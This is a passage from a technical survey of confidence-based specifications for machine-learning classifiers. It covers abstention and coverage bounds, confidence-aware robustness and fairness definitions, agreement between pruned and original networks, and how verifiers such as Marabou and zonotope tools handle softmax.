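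Suitable conditions are harder to find for photographs. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) propose partial specifications of this kind for ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles that assumes complete specifications. They distinguish sufficient conditions for a class from necessary ones. For example, an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is very likely a pedestrian, so a detector should answer "yes". An object eight feet tall or more is very likely not a pedestrian, so the detector should answer "no". A seated wheelchair user fits neither description, so the specification leaves that case to training.

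However, a program checking the first condition on an image would have to recognise legs and torsos, which are as hard to define in pixels as pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki suggest specifying a broader class where that is good enough. For example, a car can detect obstacles of any kind with conventional sensors and software, which is enough for avoiding pedestrians unless the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which is a person.

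A minimum coverage requirement removes the need to define which inputs are ambiguous. It might state that confidence must reach 0.9 on at least 75% of inputs drawn from some distribution. The one-dimensional classifier meets this requirement when inputs are evenly spread but fails it badly when they are normally distributed, so the requirement has to name the distribution.

A limit on selective risk restricts how much coverage anyone can require. Let $\mu$ be the classifier's error rate without abstention, $\alpha$ the limit on selective risk and $a$ the share of inputs on which it abstains. At most $\alpha(1-a)$ of the errors are among the answers, as a share of all inputs, and at most $a$ are among the abstentions. So $\mu \le \alpha(1-a) + a$, which gives

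$$a \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) notes that this bound applies no matter how good the confidence score is or how much data is available for setting the threshold. The road-sign classifier has an error rate of 16%. To bring selective risk down to 5%, it must abstain on at least 11.6% of images, so no threshold rule can achieve coverage above 88.4%. Coverage can reach 88.4% only if every withheld answer is wrong. The actual classifier withholds many correct answers, so its coverage is 60%.

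Some inputs should never get an answer, such as a photograph taken with the lens covered. For these a designer can make abstention compulsory, for instance by requiring confidence of at most 0.5 on every image in a specified invalid set. This is compatible with decisiveness on clear images only if the two sets don't touch, since confidence must pass through every value between 0.5 and 0.9 on the way from one to the other. (Inputs unlike the training data are difficult to specify in this way.)

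### Safety, liveness and statistical claims

A requirement to act can still be a safety property, meaning that a finite observation is enough to show any violation. For example, "Confidence in 'stop' is at least 0.9 on every clear stop sign" requires the classifier to answer, and if its confidence is 0.6 on even one such sign, it has violated the requirement. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, so no finite observation can refute it.

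Requiring a classifier to decide "eventually" is meaningful only if it keeps collecting evidence, rather than processing each image once. Suppose a sign reader processes a video frame by frame and answers once its confidence reaches 0.9. If it hasn't answered after 100 frames, it might still answer at frame 101, so no finite recording can refute "the reader eventually decides". With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property. For example, a single 30-frame recording without an answer refutes "the reader decides within 30 frames".

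The deadline also enlarges the unsure region. Suppose each frame of a video adds the same amount $x$ to the reader's logit gap, so the gap is $nx$ after $n$ frames. The reader answers once $n|x|$ reaches 2.20, which takes 22 frames if $x$ is 0.1 and 220 frames if it is 0.01. Without a deadline, the reader eventually answers unless $x$ is exactly zero, but a deadline of 30 frames leaves it undecided on every video with $|x|$ below 0.073.

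Lamport argues that no continuous physical system can make a discrete decision within a bounded time if its input has a continuous range of values. At the railway crossing, the car's position when the train arrives depends continuously on when the car reached the stop sign. Some arrival times leave the car safely across and others leave it safely waiting, so a range of times between them leaves it on the track. A driver heading for a tree is safer if the car can stop, because a stopped car won't hit the tree however long the driver takes to choose a side.

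Software normally avoids indecision because it compares stored digits and can break a tie with a fixed rule. The rule produces a label on time but doesn't make the classifier more confident. Indecision is still possible when a computer has to convert a continuous signal, such as video, into digits. Lamport notes that in properly designed circuits the chance of indecision falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a small delay can make it negligible.

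A minimum coverage requirement is a statistical claim about a population, so no single abstention can refute it, but a large sample can make it very implausible. A classifier with a true coverage of 75% would answer about 750 of 1,000 random inputs, with a standard deviation of about 14. If it answered only 600, it would almost certainly violate a 75% requirement. Because samples vary, guarantees based on them come with a stated chance of being wrong.

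| Requirement | Kind | Evidence against it | A useless model that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure on every input outside the ambiguous zone | Safety | One unsure input outside the zone | Always "stop" at 0.99 |
| Sure of "stop" on every clear stop sign | Safety | One clear stop sign below 0.9 | Always "stop" at 0.99 |
| Eventually decides | Liveness | No finite recording | Always "stop" at 0.99 |
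| Decides within 30 frames | Safety | One 30-frame recording without an answer | Always "stop" at 0.99 |
| Coverage of at least 75% | Statistical | A large sample with too few answers | Always "stop" at 0.99 |
| Abstains on every invalid image | Safety | One answer to an invalid image | Always abstains |
| Wrong answers on at most 5% of all inputs | Statistical | A large sample with too many wrong answers | Always abstains |

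### Ruling out useless models

A designer needs both types of requirement, as the last column of the table shows. A constant classifier meets every requirement to answer, and a model that always abstains meets every requirement to avoid mistakes.

Calibration doesn't rule out a constant classifier. Suppose 95% of the messages a spam filter receives are harmless, and the filter labels every message "harmless" with confidence 0.95. It is always decisive and perfectly calibrated, but it lets all the spam through. Requiring high confidence in the right class under stated conditions does rule out a constant classifier, as long as conditions are stated for at least two classes.

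Several papers from 2026 address the model that always abstains. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, studies systems that attribute security alerts to particular attack techniques or pass them to an analyst. Li writes $R$ for the share of all inputs that get a wrong automatic answer, $A$ for coverage, which the paper calls the action rate, and $Q$ for selective risk. They are related by

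$$R = A \times Q$$

At a threshold of 0.9, the road-sign classifier acts on 60% of inputs ($A = 0.60$) and is wrong on 5% of those ($Q = 0.05$), so it acts wrongly on 3% of all inputs ($R = 0.03$). A limit on $R$ alone is weak, because a system that acts on 5% of inputs and is wrong every time it acts still meets a limit of 0.05.

Such a limit applies to what Li calls a decision contract, which consists of a rule for when the system acts and a rule for which answers count as correct. Loosening either rule can lower $R$ without improving the classifier. Each original error remains as a wrong automatic answer, a case passed to a person, or a mistake that the looser rule counts as correct. At the 0.9 threshold, the road-sign classifier's 160 errors consist of 30 wrong answers and 130 withheld ones. If its owner decided that "yield" was close enough to "stop", some of the 30 would also no longer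 be counted as errors.

Li therefore requires both $R \le \alpha$ and $A \ge \rho$, where $\rho$ is a minimum action rate. The share of inputs that get a correct automatic answer is $A - R$, which is at least $\rho - \alpha$. The selective risk is $R/A$, which is at most $\alpha/\rho$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.80$, the system answers at least 75% of inputs correctly, and at most 6.25% of its answers are wrong. The road-sign classifier can't meet both limits at any threshold. At a threshold of 0.9 it acts on too few images, and at 0.7 its $R$ is 0.105, above the 0.05 limit.

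The two limits rule out a classifier that always abstains, but they allow the constant spam filter, which acts on every message and is wrong on only 5% of them. Li's evaluation uses only attack alerts, which excludes the most obvious dominant class, normal traffic. In other settings, a designer would need separate limits for each class.

Li tested the contract on six open language models and three datasets of network attacks. With a risk limit of 0.05 and a minimum action rate of 0.5, 16 of the 18 combinations passed. The bound on the action rate holds with 90% confidence for the chosen threshold, while the risk limit holds on average over possible calibration samples, so together they don't give a joint guarantee.

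The classifier caused both failures, and a different threshold would not have helped. In one of them, Mistral 7B could have acted on every alert in its dataset at some threshold, but on only 38% within the risk limit. For another model, Gemma-2 9B, the threshold was part of the problem. Li used the calibration data to find a different one, and the action rate on test data rose from 55% to 60.5% with $R$ still at 0.036.

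The work began when a conventional classifier met its risk limit by abstaining on every alert. Li later retrained that classifier 20 times, and the failure never recurred. The original failure is therefore poor evidence that classifiers often fail this way, but the algebra doesn't depend on it.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) limits selective risk directly and also requires a minimum probability of answering. Its procedure checks a grid of candidate thresholds and returns "infeasible" if none meets both requirements, so a user learns that the requirements conflict instead of getting a system that hardly ever answers. The paper also computes a lower bound on utility, which is the value of the answers minus the penalty for abstentions. Suppose each answer is worth 1 and each abstention has a penalty of 2. The road-sign classifier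 at a threshold of 0.9 then has a utility of $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, even though its selective risk is only 5%.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) also uses a minimum coverage to keep its upper bound on selective risk from becoming too large. Selective risk is the ratio $R/A$, so dividing an upper bound on $R$ by a lower bound on $A$ gives an upper bound on selective risk. If $R$ is at most 0.04 and $A$ is at least 0.50, selective risk is at most 8%. If the lower bound on $A$ is 0.05 instead, the bound on selective risk is 80%, which is useless. The paper's formula never divides by less than the required minimum coverage, and its guarantee assumes that the system meets that minimum.

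### A threshold that sent every decision to the fallback

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) describes a system in which a high confidence threshold removed every decision it was supposed to select. Liu trained networks on simple control tasks and extracted rules from logs of their behaviour, such as "in this type of state, push left". A rule's confidence was the share of logged visits to that type of state in which the network took that action. The system used only rules above the threshold, with a fallback policy for states where no rule applied.

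In a pilot with a threshold of 0.90, so few rules qualified that the fallback made 100% of the decisions on new episodes. This shows that a system can keep running after its threshold has disabled its main component. Liu then lowered the threshold to 0.70. The experiment doesn't show that 0.90 is too high for classifiers in general, because Liu tried only these two settings and the confidences were frequencies in a log, not softmax probabilities.

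A performance score might not reveal that the rules have stopped applying. In the main experiment on CartPole, a task in which the system balances a pole on a cart, the threshold was 0.70 and rules applied to 98.3% of decisions. The combined system scored 206 out of 500, while the fallback, an ensemble of the trained networks, scored the full 500 on its own. If the rules had stopped applying, the score would have gone up, and only a count of how often the fallback acted would have revealed the failure.

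A high share of rule-based decisions did not guarantee good performance either. On Acrobot, a task in which the system swings up a two-part arm, rules applied to 95.7% of decisions. But the applicable rules conflicted in 89% of all decisions, and the system scored −443, where the worst possible score is −500.

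## How does confidence change what robustness requires?

Ordinary local robustness requires the label to stay the same near a given input. For an input $x^*$ and a distance $\epsilon$, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) writes it in the standard way:

$$\forall x:\ \|x - x^*\| \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x^*))$$

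Under this definition, a changed label is always a failure and an unchanged label is always a success, regardless of the model's confidence. Both results can be misleading.

Afzal and colleagues give examples from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified a photograph as a horse with 86% confidence. After a perturbation of 16/255 of the pixel range, it classified the photograph as a deer with 24% confidence, and its confidence in "horse" was 20%. Ordinary robustness counts this as a failure, although a system that acts only above 90% confidence would not have acted on the new label. A perturbation of the same size lowered the network's confidence that another photograph showed a ship from 96% to 22%. Ordinary robustness counts this as a success because the label was still "ship", although the same system would have acted on the original image and abstained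 on the perturbed one.

### Three requirements around one input

Afzal and colleagues define three alternatives that use confidence. In the formulas below, $c^*$ is the network's label for the original input $x^*$, and $p_{c^*}(x)$ is the probability of that label at input $x$. Each formula must hold for every $x$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x^*$.

Relaxed robustness tolerates a changed label if confidence in the new label is below a threshold $\tau$:

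$$\mathrm{class}(f(x)) = c^* \ \lor\ \mathrm{conf}(f(x)) < \tau$$

With a threshold of 0.8, the "deer" answer is acceptable. Afzal and colleagues used a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region, to show that no image near the horse photograph gets a different label with confidence of 0.8 or more. The network therefore meets the relaxed requirement in that region.

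Strong robustness applies when the network is confident about the original input. The label must then stay the same, and confidence in it must stay above a second, lower threshold:

$$\mathrm{conf}(f(x^*)) \ge \tau_1 \ \Rightarrow\ \bigl(\mathrm{class}(f(x)) = c^* \ \land\ p_{c^*}(x) > \tau_2\bigr)$$

The ship photograph fails this requirement if $\tau_2$ is 0.3. An engineer can check the "if" part by running the network once on the original. If confidence is below $\tau_1$, the requirement holds without further proof. An earlier version by Casadio and colleagues limited how far the class's logit could drop, but a logit can stay the same while confidence falls sharply. If "stop" keeps a logit of 5 while "yield" rises from 0 to 5, confidence in "stop" falls from 0.99 to at most 0.5.

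Smooth robustness limits how far the probability of the original label can move in either direction:

$$|p_{c^*}(x) - p_{c^*}(x^*)| < \tau$$

This requirement doesn't directly constrain the label of the nearby input, so the label can sometimes change. The label always stays the same if the original confidence is at least $1/2 + \tau$, because the probability of $c^*$ then stays above 1/2.

The table applies all four definitions to five pairs, of which the last three are invented. The relaxed threshold is 0.8, the strong thresholds are 0.8 and 0.3, and the smooth limit is 0.3.

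| Original | Nearby input | Ordinary | Relaxed | Strong | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse 0.86 | Deer 0.24, horse 0.20 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Ship 0.96 | Ship 0.22 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Stop 0.95 | Yield 0.90, stop 0.10 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stop 0.55 | Yield 0.55, stop 0.45 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stop 0.60 | Stop 0.99 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

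In the last row, a small change makes the network much more confident in the same answer, which violates only the smooth requirement. Treating this as a violation is reasonable if someone uses the probability itself, for instance to calculate an expected cost, but less so if the system only compares the probability with a threshold.

A robustness definition can also use the labels themselves, rather than confidence, to decide which changes of label matter. Afzal and colleagues cover affinity robustness, in which a designer lists groups of labels that the network may confuse. One of their groups contains the digits 1, 7 and 9, so a 7 may be relabeled as a 9 but not as a 4. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define a version that forbids a single target label, which might allow a change from dog to cat but not from dog to truck. Relaxed robustness would allow even the change to truck if confidence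 were low enough.

### All pairs of nearby inputs

Proving that a classifier is robust around one photograph doesn't show that it is robust around the next. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that no practical number of neighbourhoods can cover a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels. This gap is easy to exploit in security because, as Chen and colleagues note, an attacker may choose inputs unlike anything in the test data.

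A global requirement covers every pair of nearby inputs instead. It can't demand equal labels for all of them, since any classifier with two classes has a boundary where the label changes. Athavale and colleagues therefore demand equal labels only if the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs:

$$\forall x, x':\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \land\ \mathrm{conf}(f(x)) > \tau \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x'))$$

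When a classifier is confident in its answer, a small change to the input must not change that answer, even to one the classifier is unsure of. This is a 2-safety property because showing a violation requires comparing the classifier's answers on two inputs.

Athavale and colleagues took the idea from Chen and colleagues, whose "high confidence" property protects malware and spam detectors. The property concerns low-cost features, which an attacker can change with little time, effort or money. For example, a website that secretly mines cryptocurrency can rename a telltale function. If the detector is confident that an item is malicious, no change to these features, however large, may make it classify the item as benign. The detector may still use low-cost features to decide borderline cases, where they improve accuracy.

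*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* calls the 2024 definition asymmetric and proposes a weaker, symmetric one, in which the network must be confident about both inputs before their labels have to match:

$$\forall x, x':\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \land\ \mathrm{conf}(f(x)) > \tau \ \land\ \mathrm{conf}(f(x')) > \tau \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x'))$$

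In the paper's example, a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence. Changing a few pixels makes the network classify it as a cat with 60% confidence. With a confidence threshold of 80%, this pair of pictures violates the asymmetric requirement but not the symmetric one.

Requiring relaxed robustness at every input is equivalent to the asymmetric definition, not the symmetric one, except when a confidence is exactly at the threshold. Suppose a network classifies one picture as a dog with 95% confidence and a nearby picture as a cat with confidence below the threshold. The symmetric definition allows this pair, and so does relaxed robustness at the dog picture. But relaxed robustness must also hold at the cat picture, and it fails there because the nearby dog picture has a different label with confidence above the threshold.

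### A network that meets only the weaker requirement

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* uses the one-dimensional classifier from the previous section to prove that the two definitions differ. The classifier answers "yes" for positive $x$ and "no" for negative $x$, with a logit gap of $|x|$. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the distance is 1.5.

Confidence is at least 0.75 when $|x|$ is at least $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. Confident "yes" inputs start at 1.10 and confident "no" inputs at −1.10. These are 2.20 apart, which is more than the allowed distance of 1.5, so no pair within that distance gets two different confident answers, and the symmetric requirement holds.

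The inputs 1.1 and −0.4 are exactly 1.5 apart. The classifier answers "yes" at 1.1 with confidence 0.7503, just above the threshold, and "no" at −0.4 with confidence 0.60. The asymmetric requirement applies when at least one answer is confident, and it fails here because the labels differ.

The asymmetric requirement keeps confident inputs more than $\epsilon$ away from any input with another label. The symmetric requirement keeps them more than $\epsilon$ away only from *confident* inputs with another label, so the space on both sides of the decision boundary counts toward $\epsilon$. For this classifier, that doubles the limit on $\epsilon$ at a given confidence threshold, from 1.10 to 2.20.

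The same difference appears if the distance is fixed and the threshold varies. At a distance of 1.5, the asymmetric requirement holds for thresholds of about 0.82 and above, and the symmetric one for thresholds of about 0.68 and above. A lower minimum threshold protects more inputs. If inputs are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the classifier's confidence is above 0.82 on 85% of them and above 0.68 on 92.5%. Instead of testing a chosen threshold, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen search for the smallest confidence, measured as a logit gap, from which a given perturbation can never change the label.

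Proving the asymmetric requirement at one threshold also proves the symmetric requirement at that threshold and all higher ones. The example shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

### Does the system really reject unsure answers?

The argument for the symmetric version depends on how the network's answers are used. If a person inspects every output below 0.8, nobody acts on the 60% "cat", so it makes little sense to call the network unsafe because of it. An 85% "cat" for the changed picture would be different, because the system would accept it.

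A different line of work builds this rejection into the classifier. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), a paper on classifiers made of decision trees, describes a definition in which two close inputs must get the same output unless the classifier returns ⊥ (declines to answer) on at least one of them. If the classifier returns ⊥ whenever its confidence is at or below the threshold, this definition is the same as the symmetric requirement. *Beyond Robustness* objects that the definition is no use for ordinary classifiers, which never return ⊥. The same objection applies to a symmetric guarantee for any system that uses the most probable label regardless of confidence, so such a system needs the asymmetric version.

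The rejection threshold also has to be at least as high as the one in the proof. Suppose an engineer proves symmetric robustness at 0.8, and the operator later lowers the rejection threshold to 0.6 because too many cases are going to human reviewers. An attacker could then change an image classified as a dog with confidence 0.95 into one classified as a cat with confidence 0.7, and the system would act on both answers even though the proof still holds. Raising the threshold is safe, because it only reduces the number of pairs that the requirement covers.

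Neither version stops an attacker from forcing the system to abstain. The ship whose confidence fell from 96% to 22% violates neither, because its label never changed. If a mail filter delivers every message it is unsure about, a spammer only needs to lower the filter's confidence to get a message through. Preventing this takes something like strong robustness, which requires the model to stay confident when the input changes.

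Strong robustness can hold for all inputs only if its two thresholds differ. If a confidence of at least 0.9 at one input guaranteed the same label with confidence above 0.9 at every input within $\epsilon$, the guarantee would also apply to the neighbours of those inputs, and so on across the whole domain. The network would then be confident of the same label everywhere, or never confident. A lower second threshold prevents this. In the one-dimensional classifier, an input with a confidence of at least 0.9 keeps its label and a confidence above 0.66 after any change of up to 1.5. A designer who wants to prevent forced abstention at that distance would therefore have to let the system act at 0.66, and only inputs that start at 0.9 or above would be protected.

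All these global requirements also cover inputs that nobody will ever see. Most possible images look like television static, and two nearby images of static with different confident labels violate a requirement just as two photographs would. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this because restricting the requirement to meaningful images would take a formal description of them, which generally doesn't exist. *Beyond Robustness* calls global properties too conservative when they ignore the distribution of the data, and cites an experiment in which only models trained specifically to meet one such property could be shown to meet it. Covering too many inputs does no harm if a proof succeeds, so the objection is strongest when a proof fails, since the counterexample may be irrelevant.

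### Fairness as robustness to one attribute

Athavale and colleagues use the same formula for fairness, with a different idea of which inputs to compare. Split each input into sensitive attributes $s$, such as gender or ethnicity, and the rest, $r$. The requirement is then

$$\forall x, x':\ s \ne s' \ \land\ \|r - r'\| \le \epsilon \ \land\ \mathrm{conf}(f(x)) > \tau \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x'))$$

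Suppose a bank's network rates a woman a good credit risk with confidence 0.9, and rates a man with the same income, savings and history a bad risk with confidence 0.55. At a threshold of 0.75, this pair violates the requirement because one of the two decisions is confident. The pair would not violate it if the confidences were 0.7 and 0.55.

That exemption is harder to justify here than for robustness, because a credit decision need not change with gender when everything else is identical. With $\epsilon = 0$, a network that ignores gender meets the requirement for every applicant at every confidence. The exemption is needed only when $\epsilon$ is positive, because two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar can fall on opposite sides of the boundary. A designer could require identical decisions for applicants who differ only in the sensitive attribute, and keep the confidence condition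 for those who also differ slightly in other ways. Without the first requirement, the rule allows gender to decide borderline cases, where a small bias is most likely to change the outcome.

The threshold may also have to be very high. Athavale and colleagues trained a network on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether defendants will reoffend. They found a pair of inputs with different ethnicities and different labels in which one decision had a confidence of 0.969. They could prove fairness only for decisions with confidence above 0.999, so the guarantee does not cover anyone whose decision falls below that level.

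Even without the exemption, a network could meet the requirement while using a stand-in for the sensitive attribute. If a lender's network ignored ethnicity but penalised certain postcodes, changing only the ethnicity field would never alter its decision.

### Agreement between two networks

Engineers often prune a network, removing some of its weights to make it smaller and faster, and then want to know whether it still behaves like the original. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) studied this for networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make small networks attractive.

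One could require the outputs of the two networks to be numerically close. But if the original gives "stop" and "yield" logits of 2.00 and 1.99, and the pruned network gives 1.99 and 2.00, no output has moved by more than 0.01 and the label has still changed. Requiring the same label for every input is usually hopeless over a large region, because pruning always alters some decisions. Teuber and colleagues instead require agreement wherever the original is confident. For an original network $f_1$, a pruned network $f_2$, a region $Y$ and a threshold $\delta$ of at least 1/2:

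$$\forall x \in Y:\ \mathrm{conf}(f_1(x)) \ge \delta \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(f_2(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f_1(x))$$

This compares two networks on the same input, whereas robustness compares one network's outputs on two inputs. Teuber and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to rely on the original network's confidence here, because people have already validated that network and trust it.

But the requirement doesn't constrain the pruned network's confidence, and the deployed system runs only that network. The pruned network may predict "stop" at 0.4 where the original predicts it at 0.95, and a system with a threshold of 0.9 would then start to abstain. It may also predict "yield" at 0.97 where the original is unsure and predicts "stop" at 0.45. An operator who sees that 0.97 can't tell that the guarantee doesn't apply. Adding the same requirement with the networks' roles swapped would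 fix the second problem, because the two would then also have to agree wherever the pruned network is confident.

### Overconfident, underconfident and wrong networks

Most of these requirements apply only above some confidence, so changing a network's confidence can change whether it meets them without changing any of its decisions. The table shows the effect of rescaling the one-dimensional classifier's logits, with a threshold of 0.75, a distance of 1.5, and inputs spread evenly from −10 to 10.

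| Logit gap | Inputs above 0.75 | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10x$ | 99% | Fails | Fails |
| $x$ | 89% | Fails | Holds |
| $x/2$ | 78% | Holds | Holds |
| $x/100$ | 0% | Holds | Holds |

The first network is so confident that the exemption applies to almost none of its inputs, so the requirement is nearly as impossible to meet as the unrestricted one. The last network's confidence never exceeds 0.525, so it meets both requirements at any distance without being confident about any input. Smooth robustness has no confidence threshold, but shrinking the logits satisfies it too, because the probability of "yes" then varies only between 0.475 and 0.525.

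Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that low-confidence networks can be safe in this empty sense. They reply that nobody wants a network that is accurate but reports low confidence, and leave the problem to research on calibration. Calibration can correct a network whose confidence is too low for its accuracy, but not one whose accuracy is also low. A two-class network that reports 0.55 for every input and is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and it meets every global requirement in the table above without ever reporting high confidence.

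*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* partly checks whether any inputs are confident enough for its guarantees to apply. Its tool tests whether some of the inputs it examines reach the threshold, and it found at least one for every set of networks except ACAS Xu, which gives pilots advice on avoiding collisions. The ACAS Xu guarantees may therefore be empty. One confident input shows that a guarantee isn't completely empty, but the guarantee could still cover only a millionth of the inputs. A minimum coverage on realistic data, measured at the same threshold, would be more informative. For three of the particle-jet networks, Teuber and colleagues could prove agreement only where the original network's confidence was at least 0.9999999. That requires a gap of at least 16 between the top two logits, and without a coverage figure we can't tell how often such a gap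 occurs.

Higher coverage doesn't make the labels right. Suppose a sign reader meets all the robustness requirements, and we swap its outputs for "stop" and "yield". Its confidence on each input stays the same, and two inputs share a label exactly when they did before, so it still meets all the requirements. But it now outputs "yield" for every stop sign it used to recognise. Similarly, a pruned network can agree perfectly with an original that is confidently wrong.

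A robustness requirement around a single input can guarantee correct answers if a person has labelled that input. Suppose the network classifies a photograph of a stop sign correctly, and the allowed changes are too small to turn it into any other sign. Ordinary local robustness then implies that every nearby answer is correct, while relaxed robustness implies this only for nearby answers at or above the confidence threshold. A global requirement also covers all the inputs that nobody has labelled, and for those it can guarantee only that the answers are consistent.

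## Can confidence requirements be proved for real networks?

Some confidence requirements can be proved, but how large a network the tools can handle depends heavily on the requirement. Tools have settled questions about the neighbourhood of one image for a network with 138 million parameters. For conditions on every pair of nearby inputs, the largest network the tools below have handled has 500 hidden units.

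For each condition, a verifier either finds a proof or a counterexample, or it runs out of time or memory without an answer.

### How a verifier works

Most verifiers handle networks made of weighted sums and ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Once we know which units output zero, the network is a linear function of its input, and linear conditions are easy to check. But 300 units can have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of zero and nonzero outputs. Wei and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Many verifiers therefore compute a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce.

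Take a small network that *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* uses as an example. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The largest possible output is 2. Suppose we want to prove that it never exceeds 2.4. Bounding the two terms separately gives at most 2 and 1, for a total of 3, which is too loose.

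A zonotope gives a tighter bound. It is a shape described by a centre and a list of directions in which one can move a limited distance, and it records how different quantities depend on the same inputs. The first sum is never negative, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second sum runs from −1 to 1, so its ReLU is at most $\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12$. The output is therefore at most $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.5$, which can't exceed 2.5. That is still too high, so the verifier splits the region at $x_1 = 0.5$ and repeats the calculation on each half. The upper bounds are now 1.67 and 2.33, both low enough to complete the proof.

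The simpler set contains every output the network can produce, but it can also contain outputs the network never produces. If everything in the set meets the condition, so does the network. But a violation in the set may be an output the network never produces, so the verifier has to split further or stop without an answer.

### Why softmax is an obstacle

Softmax uses exponentials, so it is not piecewise linear. Wei and colleagues point out that most verification work analyzes networks only up to the logits and provides little information about probabilities. Analyzing the logits is enough for requirements about labels, because softmax never changes which class has the highest score.

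A confidence requirement depends on the probabilities themselves. How far the top logit must exceed the second to reach a given confidence depends on the other logits. For a confidence of 0.9 with three classes, the required lead ranges from 2.20 to 2.89, and the set of logits that meet the requirement has a curved boundary. A tool that works with straight lines has to approximate this boundary, which effectively shifts the confidence threshold.

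### Two copies of the network

Athavale and colleagues also had to verify requirements that compare two runs of a network, while ordinary verifiers check only one. They therefore built a product network, two copies of the network side by side, so that a pair of runs becomes a single run of a larger network. For each class $i$, the verifier then searches for two inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of each other such that the first copy is confident in class $i$ and the second predicts another class.

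They used a verifier called Marabou, which accepts linear equations, ReLU, maximums and "or", but not exponentials. To remove the exponentials, they first rewrote softmax. Let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ be the sigmoid function. Then

$$p_i = \sigma\Bigl(z_i - \ln \sum_{j \ne i} e^{z_j}\Bigr)$$

Bounding the sum as in the earlier derivation of the logit gaps gives, for $K$ classes and a gap of $g$ between $z_i$ and the largest rival logit,

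$$\sigma\bigl(g - \ln(K-1)\bigr) \le p_i \le \sigma(g)$$

The 2024 paper prints the lower bound with $\ln(K-1)$ added. This must be a mistake, because with more than two classes the lower bound would then exceed the upper one. Afzal and colleagues subtract the term.

The remaining sigmoid has only one variable, and Athavale and colleagues replaced it with 35 straight segments, accurate to within 0.005. The curve bends upwards to the left of zero, where it is close to the maximum of the segments' lines, and downwards to the right, where it is close to their minimum, so Marabou can represent both halves.

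Their method uses the lower bound as the network's confidence. The difference between the two bounds is largest when $e^{-g} = 1/\sqrt{K-1}$, where it equals

$$\frac{K-2}{(\sqrt{K-1}+1)^2}$$

The approximate confidence can therefore be too low by this amount, plus up to 0.01 from the straight segments. To prove a requirement for every input with confidence above 0.9, the verifier has to run at a threshold lowered by the whole error. Ignoring the 0.01, this gives:

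| Classes | Largest error | Threshold to run for a guarantee at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The proof that this procedure is sound also assumes that the approximate confidence is above 0.5, which rules out the last row. With ten classes, the theorem can't certify any threshold below 1. At a threshold of 0.9, it can handle at most six classes. Athavale and colleagues describe the method as limited to networks with two to five outputs.

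### Small networks, and a guarantee that may be empty

Athavale and colleagues tested networks with up to 50 neurons on four datasets. One network rates loan applicants in a German credit dataset as good or bad risks, with 71% accuracy. A binary search found in 45 seconds that this network is globally robust above a confidence of 0.75. The verifier found counterexamples below 0.7.

According to the paper, the requirement holds for confidence above 0.75 at all input distances, and the experiments covered distances from 0.001 to 1.0. But if a distance of 1.0 spans the whole input region, the guarantee is empty because no input can have confidence above 0.75. The counterexamples show that the network gives both labels, so an input with confidence above 0.75 would have an input with the other label within the allowed distance, which would violate the requirement.

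Marabou took about 11 seconds each to prove that gender and age don't change the credit network's decisions at a threshold of 0.5. For the COMPAS network, it found counterexamples for gender. It also found a counterexample for ethnicity in 26 seconds at a threshold of 0.99, while the ethnicity proof at 0.999 mentioned earlier took 171 minutes.

COMPAS has three classes, so the softmax error affects the result. The network's actual confidence on the ethnicity counterexample was 0.969, so the method can't decide whether the network is fair at thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999.

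### Tracking the difference between two runs

Teuber and colleagues replaced the 35 segments with a simpler condition, the necessary logit gap described earlier. This condition is linear and fits the chosen threshold $\delta$. The lowest confidence it lets through is

$$\frac{\delta}{\delta(2-K) + K - 1}$$

For ten classes and $\delta = 0.9$, this is 0.50, an error of 0.40. At $\delta = 0.99$ it is 0.92, an error of 0.07. Teuber and colleagues proved that their error is never larger than that of the 2024 method and that it shrinks to zero as the threshold approaches 1.

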